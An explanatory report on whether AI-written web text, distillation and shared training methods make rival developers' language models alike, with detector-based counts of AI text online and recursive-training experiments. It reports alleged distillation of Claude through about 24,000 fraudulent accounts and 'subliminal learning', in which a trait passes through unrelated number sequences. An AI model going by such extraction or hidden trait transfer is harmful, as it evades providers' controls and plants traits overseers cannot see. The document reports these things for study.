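# Whether a web full of AI text is making rival developers' language models alike

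## How separately built models could come to resemble each other

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. Dozens of companies and institutes build them, mostly in competition, yet their models sometimes give the same unexpected answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The word is uncommon, so rivals with separate staff, code and data centres are unlikely to have converged on it by chance. One thing the developers share is the web, where they gather much of their training text. Chatbots now write a growing share of that text, so a new model learns partly from the output of other companies' models. This may be making the models more alike, though they might have been alike anyway.

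A model family is the line of successive models that one developer releases under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Models in one family are likely to be alike because the developer reuses data, methods and sometimes the model itself. Likeness across families is harder to explain. Models can be alike in style (their wording, formatting and most frequent answers), in refusals (which requests they decline, and in what terms) and in self-presentation (what their output says about their maker and their own nature). They can also be alike in one of these ways but not another, so two models could decline the same requests but write in different styles.

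### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of that text well. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, puts the corpus of one model, DeepSeek-V3, at 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet.

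Post-training is everything after that, up to the finished assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the contents of one such collection, about 939,000 prompts for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 111,000 come from sets that deal with when to comply and when to refuse. Another 240 are fixed question-and-answer pairs about matters such as who built the model. A developer can therefore teach refusals and self-presentation directly, with examples written for the purpose.

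*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the training stages that commonly follow SFT. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from ranked answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good output. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

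Developers vary the order of the training stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek's base model in four stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand example conversations, reinforcement learning, SFT on a broader mix of material, and more reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. The team also built a version without SFT, R1-Zero, which reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. Much of what users recognise as an assistant's manner seems to come from the later stages, so the source of a manner common to different models may lie there.

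### Four routes to likeness

The least surprising explanation is that all developers start from the same human writing. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reviewed developers' published accounts of their training data and found several overlaps. For instance, Microsoft's Phi models used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and DeepSeek used the same archive for its mathematical model. If people compare time to a river more often than to anything else, models that learned from people will do so too, even if the models have no contact with each other.

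If this account is right, base models should already resemble each other, and so should models whose training text ends before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbot prose began to reach the web in quantity. Models should also favour the answers that people favour. The account explains similarities in refusals and self-presentation less well, because few web pages declined a request in the voice of an assistant before chatbots existed.

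Similar post-training could make models alike even if they were trained on quite different corpora. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the post-training stages of several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Apertus, which a group of Swiss institutions built independently, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Developers also reuse recipes across base models, as the Allen Institute did when it applied its Tülu 3 recipe to both its own OLMo 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

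The tastes of the people who rate answers may matter as much as the order of the stages. If raters everywhere prefer polite, tidy and careful replies, every developer who follows their ratings will shift its models toward that style. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that current training tends to rely on a single, consensus notion of quality, and so fails to reward answers that are equally good but appeal to fewer people. Companies also worry about much the same lawsuits and bad publicity, which would make their models' refusals more alike.

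If post-training is the cause, base models should show little of the similarity, and it should appear during supervised fine-tuning or later. It would not depend on recent web text, so a developer could apply today's methods to a base model whose corpus ends in 2021 and get the same style. There would also be no reason for models to resemble one company's product in particular.

Distillation is more direct. A developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them. Companies mostly do this to make small, cheap models from their own large ones, but it also happens between rivals. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes several cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another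 OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

The American companies allege much larger efforts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot. These accusations come from competitors, though Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and request records.

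By Anthropic's account, most of the distillation traffic concerned programming and the use of software tools, so the purpose was to copy skills, and any borrowed style would be a by-product of copying whole answers. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which would pass on Claude's preferences but not its prose. Others asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks these were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from such topics, in which case one company's model could shape another's refusals.

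If distillation is making models alike, a student model should resemble its own teacher more than it resembles other models, and model families whose developers did not distil should not share the likeness. The likeness should normally arise in post-training and be absent from the base model. However, some developers deliberately put machine-written text into pretraining, as Microsoft did with the synthetic "textbooks" it used for Phi.

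A model can also learn from a rival's output through the web without anyone deciding that it should. People post chatbot answers on forums, blogs and shopping sites, and a developer's crawler collects the pages, which the developer then uses to train its next base model. In a statement quoted by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek says that it trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 on plain web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have acquired knowledge from other models indirectly.

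Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI output. DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but conceded that its base model, like most others, would have taken in whatever AI text was already online. This is the clearest first-hand description from a major developer of how AI text on the web gets into a model's training data. It also served the company's interests, since a developer accused of distillation has good reason to point to the web. The statement shows that exposure occurred, but not how much it changed the model.

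If exposure to AI text makes models alike, the effect should be visible in base models and should be stronger in those trained on more recent text. Models trained on no text from after November 2022 should not show it. Models should come to resemble whichever model has the most text online, presumably the most widely used one, even if their developers never queried a rival's model. All three kinds of likeness could spread this way, since the conversations that people paste into web pages include refusals and remarks such as "as an AI language model". Parikh points out that text published under a human name can spread the same habits indirectly, because people who write with an assistant adopt its favourite answers.

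| Route | Likeness in base models? | Likeness if pretraining text ends before November 2022? | Likeness runs towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same human-written corpus | Yes | Yes | Common human usage |
| Similar post-training and rater preferences | Little or none | Yes, once post-training is done | What raters and company policies favour |
| Distillation | Usually not | Yes, if the student learns from a rival's answers later | The particular teacher |
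| Exposure through the web | Yes | No | The model with most text online, probably the most widely used |

No single column is enough to identify the cause. Similarities between base models could come from shared human-written training text or from exposure to AI text on the web, and only the date of the training text can distinguish the two. Similarities to ChatGPT could come from that exposure or from distillation, because OpenAI's models are among the most widely used and are also popular teachers, as the Chinese projects show. A model family whose developer demonstrably never used distillation, or a base model from before any post-training, would help separate these two causes. Comparing models by date is also difficult because those from before 2022 are smaller and had different post-training. A clean comparison would change only the pretraining text.

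Measuring how alike models are cannot, alone, show what made them alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared models that different developers released over three years. They say their method cannot account for hidden relationships such as distillation, shared training data and common techniques. Jiang and colleagues also did not determine the cause, but named shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possibilities.

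### Scoring how alike two answers are

Refusals are fairly easy to count. Style is harder, because two models can put one idea in different words. Researchers often deal with this by means of embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two lists x and y is their cosine similarity:

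cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some studies instead report the distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

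Suppose an embedding had only four entries, measuring how much a text concerns time, water, theft and telephones. "Time is a river" might get (3, 2, 0, 0), "time is a stream" (3, 1, 0, 0), "time is a thief" (3, 0, 2, 0), and an advertisement for a phone case (0, 0, 0, 3). The river and stream sentences would then score 0.96, the river and thief sentences 9/13, or 0.69, and the river sentence and the advertisement 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, though they have hundreds of entries or more, and none of those entries has such a clear meaning.

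The two metaphors express largely unrelated ideas, and their score is as high as 0.69 mainly because both answer the same request. A similarity score therefore means little without a baseline, which is the score to expect if the effect under study were absent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues had reported average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. They call this pattern inter-model homogeneity, as distinct from intra-model repetition, where one model keeps giving similar answers to the same prompt. Those averages look like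 near-total agreement when compared with 0.11 but far more modest when compared with 0.70, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that some of the similarity remains under the stricter comparison.

The right baseline also depends on which route is being tested. Different-idea answers show how much of a score comes from the prompt, but a language model wrote those answers too, so the baseline already includes any style common to all models. Testing whether models merely repeat human habits requires human answers to the same prompts. For example, people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a group of models that nearly all make this comparison could be reproducing human usage faithfully. For exposure to AI text through the web, the natural comparison is with models whose training text predates ChatGPT.

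Human baselines have become difficult to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write answers to three prompts, but they didn't use the answers as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

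## How much of the web AI has written

AI text on the web can make models alike only if developers collect a fair amount of it. In 2022 the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Recent counts are much lower. The largest of them, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited.

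### A count of 5.1 million pages

The pages came from Common Crawl, which publishes a new snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. Visokay and colleagues used 71 snapshots, from January 2019 to August 2026. A plain random sample would have contained very few pages from the most prominent sites, so they first ranked sites by PageRank, which gives a site a high score when many well-linked sites link to it. They divided the ranking into six tiers, drew 20,000 sites from each snapshot across the tiers, and picked pages at random within each site. They took every site in the top tier because it has only about 900. To get figures for the whole crawl, they weighted each group of pages by its real size.

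The count includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. That left out 42% of what Common Crawl had captured. Much of social media is missing too, since a crawler can't get past a login.

Two detectors then classified the pages. Open Pangram is a small language model from Meta that the company Pangram trained further on texts labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. Binoculars, which has had no such training, measures how predictable a text is to two language models, on the principle that machine-written text tends to be unusually predictable. The researchers ran Binoculars only on pages that contained some English.

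The raw count from a detector can be badly off. On English pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% as AI. On one collection of AI-generated English texts, it caught 72%. Suppose those two rates held everywhere, and take 1,000 pages. If AI wrote 20 of them, the detector catches 14 and wrongly flags 44 of the 980 human pages, so it reports 5.8% when the truth is 2%. If AI wrote 240, it catches 173 and wrongly flags 34, so it reports 20.7% when the truth is 24%. The detector overstates AI text while it is rare and understates it once it is common, and a real rise of 22 points looks like a rise of 15. With known error rates, the true share can be recovered:

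true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the second case this is (20.7 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or 24%.

The actual correction was harder because error rates differ from one kind of page to another. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the old bilingual pages, and it caught only 36% of the AI text in a collection of non-English writing. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated false-alarm rates separately by language, length, site prominence and type of web address, using the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 and treating practically every flag there as a mistake. As a check, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of these old pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. They estimated detection rates from collections of labelled text, then combined all this in a statistical model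 that allowed each detector's error rates to change once after 2021.

The estimate depends heavily on that last allowance. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be raising more false alarms, for instance because people have picked up their assistants' writing habits, as Parikh suggests. Most of the alternative models the researchers tried gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate drift continually, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. The second detector, Binoculars, was little help as a check because it was almost uninformative on real web pages. In the latest snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The 24% therefore rests mostly on one detector, and the published margin of 22.9–24.4% is narrower than the real uncertainty.

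The evidence that the share of AI text has risen is stronger. When the researchers assumed that the share had stayed constant and that changes in the detectors explained the extra flags, their model fitted the data far worse. By their main estimate, the share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until early 2023 and by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

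AI text is most common on obscure sites. In the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained it. In the lowest tier, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but only about 6% on .gov and .edu. It was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The second figure is less reliable because only Open Pangram, which is weak outside English, scored those pages. These gaps barely narrowed when the researchers compared pages of similar kinds, except the one between .com and .gov or .edu, which shrank by about a fifth.

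### Why the published counts differ

Other counts range from 10% to 50%. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, gives the lowest. It sampled 10,000 random English pages from each Common Crawl snapshot since 2021. Open Pangram flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample, and the study did not correct for the detector's errors.

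In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only new web pages, dating each by when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first saved it. By mid-2025, a commercial Pangram detector classed about 35% of these new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The marketing firm Graphite studied a still narrower group, newly published English articles. Its 2025 report, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, reported that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. It used a single detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite's 2026 update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averaged the results of three detectors, which lowered the figures by 3.3 points on average. By this measure, 36% of new articles were written mainly by AI a year after ChatGPT's release and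 48% after two years. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

| Count | What it covers | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 24%, corrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |

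Much of the spread in estimates arises because some cover only new pages and others cover all pages. A snapshot taken in 2026 still contains many pages from before ChatGPT. In Pew's sample, Open Pangram flagged 10% of all pages but 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the snapshot was that recent and about 1% of the older pages were wrongly flagged. This check is rough because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

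The same difference explains how AI's share of new articles can stay flat while its share of the whole web rises, since newer pages make up more of the total each year. But if this were the only cause, the overall rise should be slowing as it approaches the level among new pages, and Visokay and colleagues found it speeding up. AI may be spreading through kinds of pages that Graphite left out, such as shop listings and small firms' home pages, or site owners may be using it to rewrite old pages. Either would fit the finding that growth is concentrated on obscure sites.

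Pew's figure for English pages is 10% and Visokay's is 33%. Both teams used Open Pangram and counted old and new pages from Common Crawl, so page age can't explain the gap. Some of the gap comes from the text they gave the detector. Pew included short pages and left in menus and other clutter. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag 13–19% of English pages if they did the same. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it.

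The cut-off probably explains some of the remaining difference. Pew Research Center set it to match the results of a commercial Pangram model, and flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the larger study. A stricter cut-off raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. Corpus builders generally strip out menus and drop near-empty pages too, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they collect.

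All four counts use a Pangram detector at least in part, so their agreement on a steep rise is not fully independent evidence. However, Graphite's other two detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, showed a similar trend, and simple word counts also suggest a rise. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent as in 2023. Words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled in frequency, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. People imitating chatbots may have contributed to this, but a model trained on these pages could learn the same habits whether people or chatbots wrote them.

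AI pages also resemble each other in meaning more than human pages do. Dolezal and colleagues measured an average embedding similarity of 0.070 among AI pages and 0.053 among the rest. They found no significant sign that writing style was becoming more uniform as AI text spread, but they measured style crudely, by comparing which three-character sequences two pages had in common.

### From the crawl to a training corpus

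Developers train on older snapshots of the web as well as the newest. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Common Crawl takes about one snapshot a month, so no more than about 20 of these can date from after ChatGPT's release. Even in early 2024, near the end of the period FineWeb covers, the AI share was only 7% on .com addresses, where it was highest, according to estimates by Visokay and colleagues.

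A corpus built today would contain more AI text. The growth rates reported by Visokay and colleagues imply that AI pages made up about 2% of the total in early 2023 and 11% in January 2025. A corpus that drew equally on every month from January 2019 to August 2026 would therefore contain roughly 5 or 6% AI pages before any filtering, less than a quarter of the share in the latest snapshot. The share of words would be somewhat higher, because AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones.

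Filtering could then raise or lower the AI share considerably. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the builders of two widely used corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, used a model to select the better pages and discarded 90% of the data. If such a filter kept AI pages at twice the rate of human ones, a crawl with 24% AI pages would yield a corpus with 39%. If it kept them at half the rate, the corpus would have 14%. A filter for educational text may well favour chatbot prose because it is tidy and explanatory, but many AI pages are probably thin marketing copy that the filter would discard.

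Some AI text is added to training data after the web pages are collected, so it isn't included in counts of AI text on the web. Su and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA had a language model rephrase web pages to increase the supply of good text. A model trained on the result learns from another model's wording, even if a person wrote the original page.

Outsiders cannot work out the final mix of training data for most leading models. Penedo and colleagues note that the training sets of Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral are not public, and that very little is known about how they were made. DeepSeek has said that its web pages contained OpenAI answers, but not what share they made up. Developers also add books, code and other material to web text, which further reduces the share of AI pages. The web counts therefore show that recent models were very probably pretrained on some AI text,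 but not how much was used for any particular model.

### Whose models wrote it

Training on AI text from the web would pull models towards the model family with the most text online, but the detectors in these studies estimate whether AI wrote a page, not which model did. The limited, mostly circumstantial evidence suggests that OpenAI's models have written the most.

By Graphite's count, AI was writing more than a third of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release, when rival chatbots were only beginning to appear. Most of the oldest AI text, which has had the most chances to enter a training corpus, therefore probably came from OpenAI's models. Graphite also describes GPT-5 as the most popular language model as of May 2026, but gives no usage figures. Popularity with users is also an imperfect guide to which models produce published text, since a company that generates thousands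 of pages may prefer a cheaper model. DeepSeek's statement is more direct evidence because it names OpenAI's models, but it covers only one developer's corpus.

Detectors could skew the estimates if they recognised one model family more easily than another. Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors on text from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Binoculars was best at detecting GPT-4o and worst at detecting Claude, while Pangram did about equally well on all three. In Graphite's tests on newer models, Pangram missed 0.35% of articles by GPT-5 and by Claude Opus 4.6, and 3.5% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gaps of this size would hardly change the totals.

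However, Graphite did not test Qwen, DeepSeek or other Chinese models, and it warns that detectors may be less accurate on models outside its test. Detection is probably least reliable on pages in languages other than English, where Open Pangram misses most AI text and OpenAI's models may account for a smaller share of it.

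## What happens when models train on each other's text

To learn how AI text on the web affects models, several groups of researchers have trained models on each other's output over several rounds and measured how they changed. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied this loop in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, which also contains the review of developers' training data mentioned earlier. They combined a mathematical theory with experiments on small language models, and found that models in the loop learn from each other's private data but also become more alike.

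### The loop

Suppose there are K developers with one model each. Every developer has some human-written data that all the others have too, such as an archive of web pages, and some private data, such as a collection of mathematics problems. It trains its first model on both. After that, each round goes as follows:

1. Every model writes the same amount of new text, which its developer puts online.
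2. Every developer collects all of this text, including what its own model wrote.
3. Every developer trains its next model on a mixture of the collected text and its original human data.

Two numbers set the mixture. The first, α, is the share of newly collected model output, so 1 − α is the share of original human data. The second, β, is the private part of that human data. (The paper's prose defines β as the public part, but its equations and experiments use it for the private part.) The full recipe is:

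α × pooled model output + (1 − α)β × private data + (1 − α)(1 − β) × shared data

With two developers and both numbers at 0.5, half of each developer's training text is model output, a quarter is private data and a quarter is shared data. Each model produced half of that output, so a quarter of each developer's training text comes from the rival's model. At α = 0 neither model trains on the other's output, and at α = 1 neither trains on human text after the first round.

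Vu and colleagues kept the old human data in the mixture because developers seem to do the same. Published accounts of the early Llama, GPT and Phi models describe reusing sources from one version to the next and adding new web text.

### What the theorems show

In their mathematical analysis, the researchers replaced language models with linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Training this model means estimating the weights.

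The paper's first theorem shows that each model's estimate is, on average, a blend of the estimates that each developer's private data would give alone and the estimate that the shared data would give. At the start, other developers' private data contribute nothing to a model's blend. They do contribute after the models exchange text, even though no developer has shared any private data. Models with more similar blends are more alike.

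The second and third theorems assume that all the human data reflect one underlying truth and that developers differ only in which parts of it their data cover. A developer with gaps in its data starts with a biased estimate, and training on other models' output can remove the bias by filling those gaps. If the mixture stays the same and each round weakens the influence of the one before, the models settle at a limit. All of them are then right on average, and their random error stops growing. This requires some human data in every round. At α = 1, the error grows by about the same amount each round and the models never settle. In a simulation with four models, setting both α and β to 0.5 gave the most accurate results overall.

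The assumption of a common truth limits how far these two theorems apply to style. If two developers' data describe the same chemistry, their models should agree more as they become more accurate. But there is no correct way to open a poem or decline a request, so only the first theorem helps there. It predicts that models will blend each other's habits to a degree that depends on the mixture.

Growing error at α = 1 is a form of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare material first and eventually become useless. Most research on collapse concerns one model training on its own output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) extended the theory to any pattern of who learns from whom. A model avoids collapse if everything it learns from traces back to a reliable source such as human data, but one collapsing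 source can make it collapse even if its other sources are sound. Having several different models also helps. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them on their pooled output. The single model did best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four performed best.

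### A one-number example

Whether the models become identical or only more similar depends on what each developer does with its old data. A drastically simplified example shows why. It represents each model by a single number, such as its average sentence length, and ignores shared data and random error. One developer's data average 10 words per sentence and the other's average 20. Both developers set α to 0.25, and the pool averages 15.

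Suppose first that each developer returns to its own original data in every round:

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 15 = 11.25

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 15 = 18.75

The gap has fallen from 10 to 7.5. The pool still averages 15, so every later round gives the same two numbers and the gap stays at 7.5.

Now suppose that each developer discards its original data and continues from the latest version of its model. The first round is the same, but the second starts from 11.25 and 18.75 and gives 12.19 and 17.81, a gap of 5.6. The third round gives 4.2. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the two models eventually become practically identical. In general, after t rounds:

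gap when returning to original data = (1 − α) × starting gap

gap when continuing from the last version = (1 − α)ᵗ × starting gap

Developers who pretrain each new base model on a corpus full of old human text are closer to the first case, where the share of AI text limits how much the models converge. If that share were 5 or 6%, roughly what a corpus drawn evenly from the web of 2019 to 2026 would contain, the gap would shrink only from 10 to about 9.5 or 9.4.

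The gap does not depend on who wrote the pool, because both developers add the same pool to their mixtures. If the 20-word model wrote all of it, the first round would give 12.5 and 20, again a gap of 7.5. A dominant model would therefore pull the others towards its own style, but the group would be no more uniform than if every model had written an equal share of the pool.

### Experiments with copies of one model

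Vu and colleagues could not afford to train language models from scratch, so they used copies of one pretrained model to stand for rival developers' models and fine-tuned (further trained) them on different data. They did this with three Meta models, OPT-350m and two sizes of Llama 3.2. The copies shared data from books, while one had science questions as its private data and the other had school mathematics problems. Each round used 12,500 examples, and most experiments ran for 15 rounds, though the larger Llama model ran for only eight.

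The researchers measured learning by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the correct text better. They measured similarity by having both models complete 200 items from each dataset and comparing the embeddings of the completions. The table shows results for the smaller Llama model with β at 0.5.

| Measure | Start | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
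| Loss: maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Loss: science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Loss: maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science items | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on maths items | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The exchange clearly helped both models. At α = 0.5, the science model became nearly as good at predicting maths answers as the maths model, although it had never trained on the maths data itself. The maths model also improved at science, and neither lost much in its own subject. Without the exchange, each model got worse at the other's subject, and without human data, the maths model lost some of what it had learned. The results were much the same for OPT and for groups of three models.

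The models also became more alike. On the science items, similarity fell slightly to 0.70 when the models did not exchange text and rose to 0.88 when half of the mixture was model output (α = 0.5). On the books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without exchange, because both models kept training on the same books. With exchange, it reached 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0.58 at α = 1. Nearly two-thirds of the rise at α = 0.5 would therefore have happened anyway. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the extra 0.05 may be partly chance.

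The larger increases on science and maths are hard to interpret as a shared style, because two models that can both solve a problem will write similar solutions. An embedding score cannot distinguish this from a shared way of writing. The pool also consisted largely of science and maths, because each model wrote its part by completing prompts from its private data. AI text on the web, by contrast, covers every subject.

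Vu and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their theory covers only linear models, and the new data in each round are purely synthetic, while a new crawl of the web still contains mostly human text. The most serious limit for the question of rival developers is that the "rivals" were copies of one model that differed only in their fine-tuning. They therefore had far fewer differences to lose than GPT and Qwen would, and they may have picked up each other's traits more easily.

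### Experiments with models from different developers

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, used models from Meta (Llama), DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. They started a simulated internet with 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the posts and wrote 40 answers to a request for one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. The researchers then added one answer from each model to the posts. After 60 rounds, the models had written nine-tenths of the posts.

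The overall distance between the three models' average answers fell from about 20 to about 5. In the first round, Llama's answer predicted a stable price, DeepSeek's dealt with adoption by companies such as PayPal, and Mistral's included the effect of new digital currencies. By the last round, all three listed institutional integration, a growing user base, regulatory decisions, market volatility and security concerns.

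The models from rival developers converged strongly, but they read the posts in their prompts rather than training on them, so their weights never changed. A model that has just read a hundred near-identical sentences and must write another will probably produce something similar. Wang and colleagues treat reading as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, but pretraining mixes any one sentence with trillions of other words.

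They also built a simplified mathematical version, in which each model is a mixture of fixed bell curves and only the proportions change, and proved that the differences between models shrink to zero. Each round leaves roughly 37% of the expected gap, much as in the second case of the one-number example. The proof assumes that the pool contains no human posts, so nothing keeps the models apart.

Liu and Han (2026) tested training more closely in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, using eight small base models from six organisations, including Qwen, OLMo, Falcon and Microsoft's Phi-2. In each of five rounds, the models wrote short continuations of human text, and the researchers fine-tuned every model on a pool of 2,100 of these. They restarted from the original base models each round, so only the text carried over.

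All eight models changed in the same direction. When each wrote an equal share of the pool, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Whether the models also became more alike depended on the embedding model used to measure the distance between them. With one designed to compare meaning, the average distance fell from 0.101 to 0.021. With another, it stayed about the same, even though all the models had moved far from where they started.

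The shared direction came mainly from a setting that Liu and Han had applied to every model. To prevent repetition, they lowered the probability of words that had already appeared in a passage, which affects function words most because they recur most. When they removed this penalty, function words became more common each round instead. The models were converging on a style that none of them had at the start and that came from how the researchers generated the text.

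*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes how a chain of learners, each learning from the previous one's output, tends to drift towards whatever biases the learners already have. Rival models with similar biases could therefore drift the same way even if each trained only on its own output.

Liu and Han also tested whether a dominant model pulls the others towards it by having Phi-2 write 28%, 50% or 90% of the pool. They chose Phi-2 because its text was the most unlike the rest, which would make any pull easy to see. The other models never ended up closer to Phi-2 than they did with equal shares, and at 90% they ended up further away. The main effect was to slow the drift. With Phi-2 writing 90% of the pool, the group was about two and a half rounds behind the equal-shares group after five rounds. Replacing half of the pool with human text also slowed the drift.

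This counts against the idea that models will come to resemble whichever model has the most text online, but the training was only one pass over 2,100 short texts. That may be too little to produce the modest pull towards a dominant writer that the one-number example predicts even when developers restart from their own data. Liu and Han think models would converge on a dominant one only if its influence could build up from round to round, but they accept that more training might have produced a pull.

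### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up another model's trait from text that has nothing to do with that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) recounts their best-known experiment, in which they gave GPT-4.1 a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of GPT-4.1, trained on those numbers, developed the same preference. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT did not develop it.

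Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation. If a teacher model and a student model start with the same internal numbers, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's numbers in the same direction as the teacher's had moved. The student therefore also acquires the teacher's other changes. In a model that started with different numbers, the same adjustment may not have the same effect.

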